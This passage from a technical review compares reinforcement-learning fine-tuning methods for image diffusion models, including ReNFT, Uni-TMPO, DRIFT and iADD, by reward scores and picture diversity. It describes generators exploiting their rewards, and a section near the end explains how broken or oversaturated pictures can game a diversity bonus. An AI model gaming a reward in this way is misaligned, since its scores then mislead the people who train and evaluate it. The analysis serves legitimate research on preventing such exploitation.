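The original generator's steps reintroduce suppressed layouts, and the trained steps keep the picture close to those with a high reward. The fourth rule matters because the θθu pictures win more often as the repair continues. The bθθ pictures won 84% of pairs at the start and fewer than half by about step 20. ReNFT therefore partly overrides its own reward to preserve diversity. Diversity peaked around step 35 and then declined slightly, as the generator began to exploit the reward again.

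On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the repaired generator had a PickScore of 23.26, which is 98.9% of the 23.51 reached by continued DiffusionNFT training. DreamSim diversity rose from 0.119 to 0.189. The percentage is less impressive than it sounds, because the original generator's score of 21.73 was already 92% of 23.51. The share of the improvement that survived is more informative:

| Generator and reward | Reward: original → trained → repaired | DreamSim diversity | Reward gain kept | Lost diversity recovered |
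|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD 3.5 Medium, PickScore | 21.73 → 23.51 → 23.26 | 0.242 → 0.119 → 0.189 | 86% | 57% |
| SD 3.5 Medium, GenEval | 0.654 → 0.946 → 0.937 | 0.339 → 0.149 → 0.231 | 97% | 43% |
| FLUX.2 klein 4B, PickScore | 21.26 → 23.38 → 23.13 | 0.246 → 0.127 → 0.169 | 88% | 35% |
| FLUX.2 klein 9B, PickScore | 22.04 → 23.35 → 23.04 | 0.232 → 0.130 → 0.175 | 76% | 44% |

This is still a good trade-off, especially on GenEval, where many different pictures can satisfy the same rule. The collapsed generator had used plain white backgrounds, which make objects easy to count. The repaired generator varied the backgrounds and still drew the correct number of objects.

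The comparison with the original generators is approximate, because the originals used prompt guidance and the trained versions did not. Stronger guidance usually reduces variety, so the true loss may be larger. The tests also don't compare ReNFT with the simple alternative of shrinking the trained LoRA weights, as Clark and colleagues did with DRaFT. ReNFT's results would be more convincing if it beat that method at the same reward.

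The repair supports the idea of suppression, because repaired pictures regained some of the layout and colours of the original generator's pictures from the same starting noise. But ReNFT has the original generator available during training and copies some of its steps, so the experiment doesn't show that the trained weights alone still contain every lost mode.

### Changing the target, the steps or the unit of reward

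Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Trajectory Matching Policy Optimization*, replace reward maximisation with a target for each group. Their method, Uni-TMPO, standardises the rewards and gives candidate i the target share

$$q_i = \frac{e^{\kappa \tilde R_i}}{\sum_j e^{\kappa \tilde R_j}},$$

where κ sets how strongly the target favours high rewards. The generator's own probabilities for the sampled denoising paths, rescaled to sum to one, give the current shares p_i. Training minimises the divergence D_KL(q‖p). For standardised rewards of 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34 and κ = 1, the targets are 61%, 25%, 10% and 4%. If the best candidate already has more than 61%, the update reduces its share, whereas GRPO would continue to reinforce it.

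An earlier version, *TMPO* (2026), attributes the gain in variety to the direction of the divergence, since D_KL(q‖p) becomes infinite if the generator gives no probability to a candidate in the target. GX-Chen and colleagues show that a sufficiently flexible model reaches the same optimum with either direction, which suggests the softer target matters more. Standardising the rewards also gives nearly tied candidates the same unequal targets as clearly different ones. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that a mode must appear in a group before it can gain probability.

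With PickScore as the reward for FLUX.1-dev, Uni-TMPO scored 24.30 and Flow-GRPO 24.23. Diversity, measured as cosine distance between DINOv2 features, was 0.258 for Uni-TMPO, 0.212 for Flow-GRPO and 0.214 for the original model. Flow-GRPO therefore lost almost no diversity here, whereas Bao and colleagues found that DreamSim distance halved on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. The generators, metrics and settings all differ, so a diversity figure from one study is a poor guide to another.

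DRIFT, the method in *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (2026), selects high-reward candidates, makes small changes to the prompts and adjusts the reward to encourage variety. Its average gains over other reinforcement-learning methods range from 3.88% to 81.42%, depending on the generator, reward and diversity metric. On Stable Diffusion 1.5 with PickScore, the average gain in DreamSim diversity is 36.32%. These averages weight weak and strong baselines equally, and some baselines beat DRIFT on individual diversity metrics.

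*iADD* (Neupane, Adhikari and colleagues, 2026) changes which denoising steps the generator learns from. Training starts with five early steps and expands to all 20 in four stages. During sampling, iADD abandons unpromising partial pictures and branches from promising ones. On animal prompts with Stable Diffusion 1.4, it reached a CLIP score of 0.383 and an average LPIPS distance of 0.769 between pictures for the same prompt, compared with 0.389 and 0.762 for DanceGRPO. Combining iADD with GRPO raised the figures to 0.413 and 0.778.

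DiverseGRPO restrains the early steps, while iADD trains them first. According to both papers, these steps have the largest effect on the picture, but that doesn't settle whether training should change them. Neupane and colleagues prove that, for the same number of trained steps, spreading them over the whole process changes the finished picture more than using only late ones, but a larger change doesn't necessarily mean more variety. In their experiments, training fewer steps, chosen from anywhere in the process, worked better than training all of them, judged mainly by the Inception Score. This score rewards pictures that a classifier assigns confidently to different classes, so it can miss variation in pose or lighting. Nobody has compared DiverseGRPO and iADD on the same generator.

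*Optimizing Visual Generative Models via Distribution-wise Rewards* (2026) scores a whole set of pictures. PickScore would give a hundred copies of one perfect dog a high average score, but a metric that compares their distribution with that of real dog photographs would penalise them. Computing such a metric from scratch for every update would take too many images, so the method replaces a subset of a larger set with new pictures and uses the resulting set's score as the advantage. The method suits SiT, which generates pictures of a given class, but is harder to apply to an unusual text prompt, for which no set of real pictures exists.

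The same paper also uses the set-level reward to learn how to combine several saved versions of a model. This method keeps the ordinary deterministic sampler and avoids the mismatch between noisy training steps and deterministic generation.

### Can a generator game a diversity bonus?

A bonus for being different can reward bad pictures. If one picture in a DiverseGRPO group of 12 is badly broken and forms its own cluster, it gets a bonus of 2.42, while the other 11 get 0.73 each. Its quality score must be more than 1.69 below theirs for it to rank below them. Spectral clustering also divides the pictures into a chosen number of clusters even if they are nearly identical, so a slightly different background may earn a bonus.

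When Bao and colleagues shortened ReNFT's patterns to bθ and θu, the reward collapsed and the pictures became degenerate, with abnormal saturation and contrast, which raised measured diversity. In the DRaFT experiments, a large bonus for LPIPS distance could make pictures overly stylised.

Restricting the diversity bonus to good pictures reduces the risk of rewarding distortion. MARA requires a minimum reward, and GARDO's diversity term applies only to candidates with positive advantages. Both still depend on the scorer's accuracy, so a distorted picture that scores well can be rewarded as diverse. Measuring diversity with a different model from the one used in training would at least expose gains that appear only under the training model.

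### When people want variety

Variety is most useful when a prompt leaves something open and the user can choose. Suppose someone wants a dog in profile but doesn't say so, and an application shows four pictures. If the generator draws profiles half the time, the chance of getting at least one is 94%. If it draws them 27% of the time, the chance is 71%, and at 0.7% it is about 3%. Asking for a profile explicitly helps only if the generator still follows such requests, which is the ability that DivGenBench tests.

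A detailed prompt leaves less room for useful variation, and the number of objects or the spelling of a sign shouldn't vary at all. Someone restoring a family photograph probably wants every seed to give the same face, so the smaller spread between seeds in the DP²O-SR experiments could count as an improvement. A single bonus weight for all prompts may therefore be too weak for "a dog" and too strong for "four giraffes beside a red car".
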